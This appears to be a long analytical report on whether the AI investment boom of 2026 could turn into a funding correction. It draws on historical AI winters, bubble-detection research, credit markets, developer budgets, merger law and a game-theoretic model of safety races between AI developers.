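An AI winter is a period when funders lose faith in AI research and withdraw their support. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised. Methods that worked on toy problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The council then cut its support for AI at most British universities. American defence funders became stricter about requiring practical results in the same years.

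A spending-to-capability ratio is best suited to this kind of failure. The funders were government agencies that expected no revenue, so they were mainly buying capability. If programs had still solved only toy problems after several years of funding, the ratio would have worsened for the same reason that the funders left. It might not have given much warning, though, because nobody regularly measured AI capability, and Lighthill's report both assessed it and triggered the cut.

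An AI programme could lose funding even after meeting its target. The American defence research agency DARPA paid for a five-year project on speech recognition, and in 1976 a system called Harpy met the project's target of understanding sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary. DARPA still declined to fund a follow-up.

The second AI winter had more than one cause. In the early 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. One saved the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by choosing parts for customers' orders. But expert systems were costly to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover. Many ran on expensive computers designed for Lisp, a programming language popular in AI. The market for these computers, worth about half a billion dollars a year, collapsed in 1987 because ordinary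 workstations had become cheaper and faster. A spending-to-capability ratio could have been used to detect the disappointing software. The hardware makers' failure was more like the fibre glut, since computing per dollar improved too fast for their machines to keep their price.

### Perez's two phases and the rival explanations

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez gives a general account of why useful technologies ruin investors. Each technological revolution, she argues, begins with an installation period, when financiers fund new infrastructure far ahead of its productive use. This period ends in a frenzy and usually a crash. In the deployment period that follows, the rest of the economy learns to use the infrastructure. Goswami applies the idea to AI and calls the boom a "productive bubble", whose infrastructure will probably outlast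 the companies funding it.

The theory fits fibre well and British railways less well. Britain had railway manias in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s, with profitable operation in between, so it is hard to say when installation ended. The AI winters left little infrastructure to deploy. The theory also does not predict when a crash will come, so an investor cannot use it to tell whether 2026 is early or late in the frenzy.

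Another objection is that Perez's examples are all technologies that succeeded. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) argues that picking out successes in hindsight makes reasonable prices look foolish. In the paper's model, investors do not know how much a new technology will raise productivity, and they learn by watching it work on a small scale. Good news raises expected profits and share prices. But it also makes wide adoption more likely, after which a setback to the technology would hurt the whole economy. Investors cannot diversify away that risk, so they pay less for the shares. Prices therefore rise and then fall even though investors are rational and could not have predicted the fall.

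Pástor and Veronesi found matching patterns in two episodes. American railway shares fell more than other shares leading up to 1857, about when they think it became clear that the country would adopt railways on a large scale. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq's volatility tripled and its sensitivity to movements in the overall market doubled.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code and found that the price bubble appears only when the economy has a single fixed date on which to adopt the technology or reject it permanently. Just before that date, a little good news can change the likely outcome from rejection to adoption, and the risk jumps. If companies can adopt at any time, the risk builds gradually and share prices rise throughout.

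Their second test used the dot-com crash. The model requires prices to fall while expected profits are still rising, but the profitability of Nasdaq companies fell sharply as their shares collapsed. In the AI boom, prices and profits had risen together up to their study in March 2026. The dot-com result weakens the argument that technology crashes are harmless adjustments to risk. It suggests that falling profits deserve more attention than the state of the technology, though it doesn't prove Perez right.

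### Whether anyone can call a crash in advance

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, looked for every American industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had also beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases and counted a crash whenever prices then fell by 40% or more within two years. There were 21 crashes. The odds rose with the size of the gain over the market:

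| Gain over the market in two years | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Investors who bought after these run-ups still earned about as much as the market on average. This is compatible with the frequent crashes because the industries that did not crash often did very well. For example, if 53% of purchases lose 40% and the average return is 20%, the other 47% must gain about 88%. Health-sector shares doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose more than 65% a year for another three years. Even in the industries that crashed, prices peaked an average of six months after the run-up first qualified, having gained another 30%.

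Crashes were more likely after run-ups in which prices had become more volatile, the rise had been abrupt, companies were issuing more shares, and newer companies had gained more than older ones. Alphabet's $12.4 billion share sale is an example of such issuance, though one company's sale is weak evidence about an industry. Sales growth did not help identify which American run-ups would crash. This matters for the optimists' case because Anthropic's rapid revenue growth is one of their main reasons for confidence.

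The sample has only 40 cases, and some overlap. Four come from the technology boom of the late 1990s and several more from 1929. Greenwood and colleagues found a similar rise in crash risk in other countries between 1985 and 2014, so the result is less likely to be a fluke.

A different approach looks for prices that feed on themselves. The standard test fits an equation in which the change in price depends on the previous price:

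change in price = a + b × previous price + random shocks

If b is zero, the price changes randomly, apart from a steady drift. If b is clearly above zero, a higher price leads to faster growth, and economists call the path explosive. Central banks use tests like this to watch for bubbles.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, show that a new technology can set off the test without a bubble. A share's justified price includes the discounted value of all the extra dividend growth that the technology will bring. With their discount factor of about 0.97 a year, ten extra percentage points of growth for five years raise the justified price by about 60% today. As investors come to expect such a period, the price rises explosively because the justified price has risen. In simulations without speculation, the standard test reported a bubble in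 93% of cases when applied to prices and in 100% when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends, compared with an intended false-positive rate of 5%.

Chen and colleagues then estimated how much of the Nasdaq's price productivity, computer investment and patents could explain, and tested only the remainder for a bubble. This narrowed the dot-com bubble to December 1999 through March 2000. For the AI rally of 2020–2025, the test found no bubble in the index, but still found signs of bubbles in Tesla and Apple. The test can understate a bubble, because a bubble can itself raise investment and patenting. When cheap share capital pays for data centres, part of the excess is counted as fundamentals and left out of the remainder. Chen and colleagues accept this, and claim only that their result limits how large any bubble can be.

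Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble? Robust Date-Stamping for Periods of Exuberance*, adjusted a bubble test to account for volatile periods, which can look like bubbles. They found no significant bubble in the Nasdaq from 2020 to 2026, but they did find continuing bubbles in Alphabet and the chipmaker TSMC, and one in Nvidia from January to August 2024.

Their method dates the start of the dot-com bubble to April 1995, more than four years before the date given by Chen and colleagues. An investor who sold then would have missed nearly all of the rise. Even at the bottom in October 2002, the Nasdaq was almost 50% above its January 1995 level. A test that correctly detects a bubble can therefore still be useless for deciding when to sell.

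Chelikavada and Bennett (2025), in *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*, tried to use research citations to predict financial bubbles. They mapped who cited whom in web research from 1994 to 2001 and in AI research from 2017 to 2024, added market data, and trained models on the first period to forecast the second. The dot-com patterns did not carry over to AI. They conclude that AI is either a new kind of bubble or not a bubble. Their models could hardly have told these two possibilities apart, because they had only one past bubble to learn from.

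### How the AI boom differs

The largest buyers of AI chips are among the most profitable companies in the world, whereas many fibre builders depended on borrowed money and had little other business. If AI sales disappoint, Microsoft's profits would fall, but a telecom company with disappointing sales lost the means to pay its lenders. Goswami compares OpenAI and Anthropic with the telecom companies because they too relied on outside finance. That comparison now fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 more than covered its computing costs.

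Strong companies can still overbuild together. Goswami describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by investing heavily, whatever its rivals do. A company that spends too much loses money, but it could lose its whole business if it falls behind. They therefore all invest heavily, even if they would all be better off spending less. Railway companies competing for the same routes had a similar problem, and their spending reached its limit when shareholders could not pay any more.

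Debt is making the AI boom look more like earlier booms. Goswami cites a projection by the research firm CreditSights that capital spending would take 94% of the largest companies' operating cash flow after dividends and share buybacks. Alphabet's spending has since passed 100% by this measure, and the company has sold bonds. Suppliers are also financing their customers, as telecom equipment makers did in the 1990s. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, whose finance chief, Sarah Friar, said most of the money would go back to Nvidia. Goldman Sachs estimated that such arrangements could account for up to 15% of Nvidia's sales by 2027. If one of these companies cuts its spending, the others lose a customer and a source of funds.

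AI capacity is also much more heavily used than fibre was. In Northern Virginia, the largest American data-centre market, less than 1% of rentable space was vacant in 2024. A glut could still follow when the projects under construction open. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, warn that investors may be financing data centres for longer than the equipment inside them stays competitive. They judge that AI is a real revolution with bubbles in some parts, such as highly valued private developers and speculative data-centre projects, but that leading chipmakers' earnings support their valuations.

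Chips also lose their value much faster than rails or conduits. It took about a decade to use up the spare fibre capacity, and a British railway line that opened in 1848 could still earn money in 1905. If about 65% of the money goes into computing equipment, a data centre's building, power connection and cooling system account for about a third of its original cost. If a crash leaves the data centre idle for five years, its next owner will get those but will have to buy new chips.

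## How a funding cut would reach AI developers

A fall in share prices leaves existing AI chips in place but makes new ones harder to fund. Lenders charge more, so cloud companies that rely on loans cancel projects or go bankrupt. Investors pay less for new shares in AI developers, which then hire fewer people and use less compute. By early December 2026, lenders had raised their rates and some projects had stalled, but the largest cloud companies still planned to spend more in 2027.

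### The market falls of autumn 2026

The sharpest fall came on November 5. According to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026), the Nasdaq had its biggest one-day drop in 19 months, Nvidia lost 9.26%, and the chipmakers AMD and Micron each lost more than 17%. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the Nasdaq about 12% below its October record. Traders call a price fall of 10% or more a correction, but such a fall need not lead to a funding correction.

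The trigger was largely political. Two days earlier, voters in the American midterm elections had backed limits on data centres. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028. Chip shares had already been falling for weeks. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reports that the main index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

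Chinese technology shares fell further. Faisal's *China's AI Bubble Has Burst* (2026) reports that the Hang Seng Tech index in Hong Kong was down 38% for the year in late November. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026) reports that the STAR 50, an index of mainland technology and chip companies, lost 40% in under four months. Both falls are about as large as the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues counted as a crash. Some of the causes were local. Faisal points to American restrictions on chip exports and disappointing company results, and IANS's *China stocks enter bear market as AI enthusiasm fades* (2026) adds worries about consumer demand.

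Yet two weeks after the November sell-off, Anthropic went public. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, and that the price rose 17% on the first day. The price fell below $83 within a week (Terrats, 2026, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*), but on December 4 it was about 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini. Investors who were selling chip shares were still willing to fund a developer with fast-growing revenue.

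### Dearer loans

Technology companies borrowed about $500 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from almost nothing in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). An adviser quoted there estimates that AI accounts for 25% of all corporate bond sales, up from 4% two years earlier. Meta has had to offer more than 7% a year, and riskier data-centre companies more than 9%.

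The American government was paying over 5.3% on ten-year bonds in early October, the most since 2002, partly because of inflation caused by the war against Iran and high energy prices. Meta was therefore paying roughly 2 percentage points more than the government. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reports that in mid-October the yield on the neocloud CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%, about 10 points above the government's rate, and its shares lost about 15.5% in a day. *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (Kobie, 2026) links the sector's fall to a downgrade by the bank Barclays and a warning from the research firm Gartner about AI infrastructure spending.

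In the earlier example, a cloud company buys $6 million of servers. If it borrows the full price and repays it in equal yearly instalments over five years, it pays $1.54 million a year at 9% and $1.79 million at 15%. The servers earn $2.2 million a year in rent, so the higher rate cuts the amount left for power, staff and profit from $660,000 to $410,000. If rents also fell by 20%, they would not cover the payments at 15%. The higher rate applies only to new loans, so a company with fixed-rate debt can wait for rates to fall. But CoreWeave and its rivals need new loans to keep growing and to replace old ones as they come due.

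Some lenders stopped lending. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that worldwide sales of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Monthly totals vary a lot, because a few large deals can dominate a month and companies sell fewer bonds in the summer, but these factors don't easily explain an 80% fall.

Lenders did not treat all projects alike. Twenty American data-centre bonds, worth $45.6 billion together, each depend on rent from the tenants of a particular project. 董, in *Coreweave是否会引爆美国垃圾债市场？*, a Chinese financial news report, gives Morgan Stanley's figures for how much more than the government these projects had to pay in late September:

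| Who stands behind the rent | Extra interest above government bonds |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about 1.5 points |
| A smaller tenant, with Google's guarantee | about 1.95 points |
| CoreWeave | about 4 points |

The bonds had similar structures and credit ratings, so the difference mostly reflects the tenant. A project backed by a hyperscaler could still borrow fairly cheaply, which limits how far a credit squeeze on neoclouds spreads.

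### Cancelled leases and failing neoclouds

CoreWeave typically signs data-centre leases of 15 years or more and rents the capacity to customers such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for shorter periods. If customers leave after five years, CoreWeave still owes ten years of rent on a 15-year lease. Parekh puts CoreWeave's liabilities at $72 billion across 51 data centres.

The price of insuring a company's debt gives a rough estimate of its chance of default. In mid-October, five-year insurance on CoreWeave's debt cost 11.17% of the insured amount each year. Lenders usually assume they would lose 60% of the debt in a default, so the yearly chance of default is about 11.17 / 60, or 18.6%. Over five years the chance is 1 − e^(−0.93), or 61%, close to the 63% that 董 reports. Insurance on the debt of Oracle, the software and cloud company, cost 2.88% a year, which gives a five-year chance of about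 21%. Sellers of insurance want a profit for taking the risk, so the true chances are probably lower. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally". Parekh notes that the shares recovered somewhat after Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke in the company's support.

If CoreWeave stopped paying rent, the losses would spread to its landlords. Its rent helps back seven of the twenty bonds, which are worth $14.1 billion and finance data centres owned by companies such as Applied Digital, Core Scientific and Galaxy Digital. Oracle is a larger danger. It has $125 billion of debt and is building data centres for OpenAI, and its bonds are rated only slightly above the minimum that many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold. A downgrade could force them to sell those bonds at the same time, which would raise other AI companies'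 borrowing costs too. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in late September that "the risk of a sharper correction persists", particularly if worries about the pace of AI development or adoption reduced expected earnings.

A neocloud can also lose customers if it falls behind schedule. Nscale, a British neocloud, has a $45 billion deal with Anthropic, but Anthropic can end it if a large project in West Virginia is late. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and plans for nearly 500,000. A shortage of loans could delay the project, the delay could lead Anthropic to end the contract, and without the contract no lender would pay for the rest. Microsoft has already pulled out of Nscale's first British data centre, according to a press report that Parekh cites, though apparently because the site may not get electricity until the 2030s.

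### Suppliers that fund their own customers

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, and the developer uses the money to buy chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of gross profit. In effect, it has spent $3 billion making chips and received $10 billion of shares in return. If the developer succeeds, this is an excellent investment. If the developer's value halves, the chipmaker loses $5 billion on the shares and probably loses the next order too.

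Circular financing can be reasonable. A chipmaker knows its customers' technical plans better than a bank does, and a developer with real sales might have bought the same chips with other funding. It becomes dangerous when the customer could not pay otherwise, because the sales then look like demand when they partly reflect the supplier's own funding. Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI is the best-known case of circular financing. Wang and Chen include circular private funding and growing debt among the conditions under which an AI downturn would threaten the wider financial system.

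SB Energy, a data-centre company, has owners and customers that overlap more. The Japanese investment company SoftBank owns most of it, and OpenAI and Nvidia have backed it. It has $430 billion of contracted future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, and needs $174 billion to build what it has promised. Parekh notes that it has not completed any data centres and that its stock-market listing, at a value of $50 billion, is on hold. At its late-November rate, OpenAI's entire revenue would take more than eight years to reach $430 billion. The value of the contracts therefore depends on how much lenders expect OpenAI to grow, and that growth depends partly on data centres the lenders have yet to finance.

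### What a developer would cut

A developer that spends more than it earns has to sell shares or borrow. If private investors value it at $800 billion before the sale, raising $40 billion means selling 4.8% of the company. At $400 billion it means selling 9.1%, and at $200 billion, 16.7%. A lower valuation therefore mainly hurts the existing owners. The developer cuts compute only if investors refuse to buy at any acceptable price, or if the owners would rather shrink the budget than give up so much of the company. Employees who hold shares also lose from a lower valuation, so the developer may have to pay more cash to keep them, which leaves less for chips.

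Suppose a developer divides its budget as Anthropic did in 2025, with 42% for research compute, 28% for serving customers and 30% for staff and everything else, and then loses a quarter of that budget. It would protect the compute that serves customers, because customers pay for it, so the other 72% would have to shrink by about 35%. If half of the research compute is under contracts that the company can't cancel, only 51% of the budget can be cut, and that part would have to shrink by about half. Salaries are a large share of that part, so a hiring freeze is a likely first step, and layoffs could follow.

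After a funding cut, a developer might still release its next model on time, because the final training run takes only a small part of the compute budget. But it would have less money for the experiments that decide what goes into the run. The cut would therefore reduce new ideas first and weaken models only later, unless the company had been counting on much larger training runs. How much progress would slow is uncertain, for the reasons given earlier about the link between compute and algorithms.

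### Where the chain can stop

A developer with a profitable parent, such as Alphabet's Google DeepMind, needs no outside investors. If Alphabet could not borrow or sell shares, it could still invest about $42.5 billion a quarter by spending all of its operating cash on data centres. That is 17% less than it spent in the third quarter but more than it spent in the first. Alphabet's shareholders might object to this, and a recession would shrink its advertising income, so a parent's profits would soften a funding cut but don't rule one out.

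Signed contracts also protect developers, at least for a while. Gibson (2026), in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure*, reports that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to another neocloud, Lambda, in 2026. These commitments reassure the neocloud's lenders and reserve capacity for the developer. But Gibson also finds that neoclouds are spending far more cash than they bring in. If a neocloud went bankrupt before building a data centre, the developer would probably not get the capacity it had reserved there.

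Anthropic's cash is a stronger protection. If the company issued all the shares in its offering itself, the $81 billion raised would pay for about two years of compute at the third quarter's rate of close to $40 billion a year, even with no revenue. If compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, the money would last a little under a year. Revenue already covered the whole compute bill in the third quarter, so Anthropic could keep spending at that rate through a long crash, though it might find it harder to keep quadrupling its spending. Later swings in the share price affect only what it could raise by selling more shares, not what it has already raised.

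The chips already in data centres would keep running if anyone could earn money from them. Phillips (2026), in *Wall Street's $800 Billion AI Data Center Bet Is Showing Cracks*, compares them to smartphones, which lose value quickly, unlike fibre, and expects obsolete data centres to be nearly worthless. That may be right for old chips in a glut, but not for recent chips in a bankrupt company's data centre. Suppose a new owner buys the $6 million of servers for $1.5 million and spends $500,000 a year on power and staff. To recover the purchase price in 2.7 years, as the first owner would have, it needs rent of only about $1.06 million a year, about half the original $2.2 million.

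Lower rents for chips could leave some developers with more compute after a crash than before. A developer whose compute budget fell by 30% while rents halved could rent 40% more. Developers as a group cannot use more chips than exist, so those who still had money would gain compute at the expense of those who did not.

Rents also help distinguish a shortage of money from a shortage of electricity or building sites, both of which lead to fewer new data centres. If investors stop paying because demand is weak, customers leave and rents fall, but if construction is late, customers queue and rents stay high. In November 2026 the evidence pointed to late construction. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that analysts were trimming their forecasts while companies that rent out chips said customers were lined up for years. Parekh cites a count of at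 least 47 large American projects that local opponents, regulators or owners had delayed, withdrawn or blocked during the year.

Governments can also replace private money. China Economic Review's *Stock market review: shift away from tech* (2026) reports that Beijing was still directing capital to AI and chips while technology shares fell, so a market fall may reduce access to compute less in China than in the United States.

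### Which indicators moved first

| Time in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| Late June | Asian technology shares fell, and South Korea's main index slumped by more than 8% |
| June to September | Monthly sales of AI debt dropped by 80% |
| July | The Nasdaq fell nearly 7%, then recovered to a record in October |
| Mid-October | CoreWeave's bond yields passed 15% |
| November 5 | The Nasdaq fell 5.52% |
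| November 17 | The research firm SemiAnalysis announced a lower forecast of chip spending |
| By early December | No fall yet in the largest companies' capex plans |

Asian shares and the debt market moved months before American shares did. Zhang (2026), in *Hang Seng Index heads for worst week in over a year*, described the June sell-off as it happened, and China Economic Review's *Stock market review: two stories for tech* (2026) reported another on the mainland in early August. An investor who treated every such fall as a warning would also have sold in July, shortly before the Nasdaq reached new highs. Debt sales and the weakest borrowers' yields look more useful, because companies need the loans to build, but one episode is not enough to show that these signals are reliable.

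Spending forecasts were a late warning sign. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) gives three reasons for the cut: slower growth in new revenue at the leading developers, tighter financing, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres. It does not list weak progress in AI as a reason. Only a month earlier, the research firm TrendForce had forecast that nine large cloud companies, including four Chinese ones, would raise their capital spending from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

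Spending-to-capability ratios gave no warning. In November the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose again, time horizons were growing faster than Anthropic's spending, and the price of a fixed score was still falling. Dollars per point rose, but they also rise in years without a correction.

The ratios gave no warning of the sell-off because interest rates, debt, an election and doubts about revenue caused it. They would be more likely to detect the danger described by the Bank of England, in which slower AI development lowers expected earnings. It is also too early to say that the ratios should have given a warning, because investment had not fallen by early December. If it never does, the fall in share prices will have been a false signal.

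### Three cases for a correction

The effects of a correction on competition, open-weight models and safety depend on how deep it is. The three cases below are assumptions, not forecasts, with no probabilities assigned. They start from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which puts capex at $777 billion in 2026 and gives analysts' average forecasts of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.2 trillion in 2028.

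| Case | Hyperscaler capex in 2027 and 2028 | Outside money for developers | Equipment and buildings at the end of 2028, compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price fall | $1.1tn, then $1.2tn | As planned, but at lower valuations | 2.1 times |
| Plateau | $777bn each year | Stays at the 2026 level | 1.7 times |
| Halving | About $390bn each year | Falls by half | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up five years of capex, assuming all of it lasts five years. The total was about $1.75 trillion at the end of 2026. It counts dollars, not operations, and includes spending unrelated to AI.

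In the halving case, the stock of equipment keeps growing because 2026 purchases were so much larger than the amount of equipment wearing out. Capex would be $390 billion, slightly below 2025's $416 billion, which was then a record. Growth in the stock would slow to about 13% a year, compared with 59% in 2026, and a developer that had planned for its compute to quadruple would experience this as a severe shortage. A halving is not extreme by historical standards, since British railway investment fell by 70% in the three years after 1847.

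The market in early December 2026 was closest to the price-fall case. Analysts already forecast something like a plateau after 2027, at a much higher level, with capex of $1.1–1.2 trillion a year until 2030. A company that borrows in 2026 expecting endless growth could therefore be in trouble by 2028 even if all these forecasts are right.

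## Competition and mergers when money is short

If investment in AI halved, some developers would have to shrink or sell themselves, while others could carry on almost as before. This matters for safety because a developer that fears falling behind is under pressure to test its models less and release them sooner. A correction could ease this pressure by removing rivals, or increase it if the remaining companies urgently needed sales.

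### Which developers could keep going

| Developer | Main source of money | Likely position if investment halved |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's advertising and cloud income | Keeps most of its budget |
| Meta | Advertising | Keeps training, if shareholders allow it |
| Anthropic | Sales and its share offering | Holds spending level but stops quadrupling it |
| OpenAI | Sales and private investors | Cuts deeply or finds a rescuer |
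| Chinese developers | Parent companies, investors and the state | Depends largely on Beijing |

Google DeepMind is the most financially secure of these, since Alphabet could pay for most of its data centres without borrowing. Meta also has a large advertising income, but its operating profit fell by 37% in the third quarter. Neither company is likely to run out of money, though shareholders could demand an end to spending that brings in little direct revenue. xAI also relies on its owner, SpaceX, for money.

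OpenAI is more exposed, because it expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. If its revenue stayed at about $50 billion a year, it would be spending $90 billion. If investors supplied only half of the missing $40 billion, it would have to cut spending by $20 billion, or 22%. Smaller private developers with few sales have even less protection, so they are the most likely to be sold.

### What a buyer could purchase

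American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. To assess a merger, regulators square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume a merger is harmful if it raises the total by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. Five developers with equal shares of the market would give a total of 2,000, and a merger of two of them would raise it to 2,800.

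A company in serious trouble can ask for an exception to merger rules, but in *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court limited this failing-firm defence to companies that face collapse, have little hope of reorganising and can find no other buyer. OpenAI could probably reorganise in bankruptcy, so Google would struggle to use the defence to buy it. Microsoft or Nvidia might face fewer objections, although Microsoft sells its own AI products. A rescue by either would leave the number of leading developers unchanged, but one more of them would belong to a giant company.

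Large companies have also obtained start-ups' people and technology without buying the companies. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* describes how Microsoft hired the founders and 70 employees of Inflection AI in March 2024. Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, and Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. Three months later, the founders of Adept AI and about two thirds of its staff moved to Amazon. Senator Warren's office (2026) also cites Meta's June 2025 deal with Scale AI, in which Meta hired the start-up's chief executive and took a large minority stake.

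These deals, known as reverse acqui-hires, can escape the usual review. Companies must notify regulators of mergers worth more than $133.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Microsoft paid Inflection nearly five times that amount, but hiring people and licensing software is not a merger in the ordinary sense. Mark Meador, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the agency can examine such deals even if the companies never filed for review.

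Regulators worry that companies may use acquihires to avoid merger notification, and that the deals may cripple young rivals even though nobody formally buys them, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). In Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026), the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, confirmed that it had begun to look at these deals. Three Democratic senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), urged regulators to apply normal merger review. Nvidia had licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its founder, and by September the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid review, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. If the government wins such a case, acquihires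 will become much less useful.

In a correction, both sides would have more reason to make deals in which the buyer hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology. A start-up that cannot raise money needs a quick way to repay its investors, and the buyer can avoid taking on the start-up's debts and contracts. Such a deal could do a lot of damage if it involved a large developer. OpenAI accounts for most of the $430 billion in contracts held by the data-centre company SB Energy. If a buyer hired OpenAI's researchers and licensed its models, SB Energy would have a claim on a company with few staff and shrinking sales.

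### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can trade safety for speed. Each of the *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

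Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means that skill counts for more in the race and skipping precautions for less.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε of risk in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

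s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, but it has to deter the runner-up from overtaking it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can overtake it only by lowering its own safety level to s − Δ, which gives a payoff of s − Δ. Staying behind gives a payoff of s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level can be at most 0.4.

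In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three versions when μ is 2 and *e* is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, and so does more knowledge of capabilities. But extra teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. Armstrong and colleagues still consider merging teams the most helpful way to reduce their number.

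### Fewer developers and a smaller prize

AI developers are closest to the version of the model in which everyone knows everyone's capabilities, because public benchmarks show roughly where each company stands. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A tie is the worst case in the model, because any effort a tied company spent on safety would put it behind its rival.

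A correction would probably reduce the number of teams, and it would also shrink the prize for winning. The model fixes the value of success at 1, so it has no separate term for the size of the prize, but a smaller prize can be represented as lower enmity. Suppose a developer's owners get a benefit *B* from powerful AI whoever builds it, and an extra prize *P* only if they win. A rival's success is then worth B/(B + P) as much to them as their own, so enmity is e = P/(B + P). If *P* equals *B*, enmity is 1/2, and if a correction then halves *P*, enmity falls to 1/3.

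A rival's success is worth nothing to owners who will be ruined unless they win, so *B* is zero and enmity is 1, however small the prize. The next table shows how this affects the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and everyone knows all the capabilities.

| Situation | Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 5 | 1/2 | 45% |
| Two teams drop out | 3 | 1/2 | 32% |
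| Two drop out and the prize halves | 3 | 1/3 | 22% |
| Two drop out and the others face ruin if they lose | 3 | 1 | 53% |

The percentages depend on invented inputs, but their order is informative. In this model, three desperate teams are more dangerous than five comfortable ones, so the survivors' finances can matter more than their number. A correction that left Alphabet, Meta and a profitable Anthropic would be closer to the third row, while one that left several indebted companies competing for the same customers would be closer to the last.

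The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas developers release new AI models every few months and several can earn money at once. It also assigns capability at random, though in practice capability depends partly on compute. A correction that left most developers short of money while Alphabet kept buying chips could give Google DeepMind a large lead, which in the model would let it be more careful.

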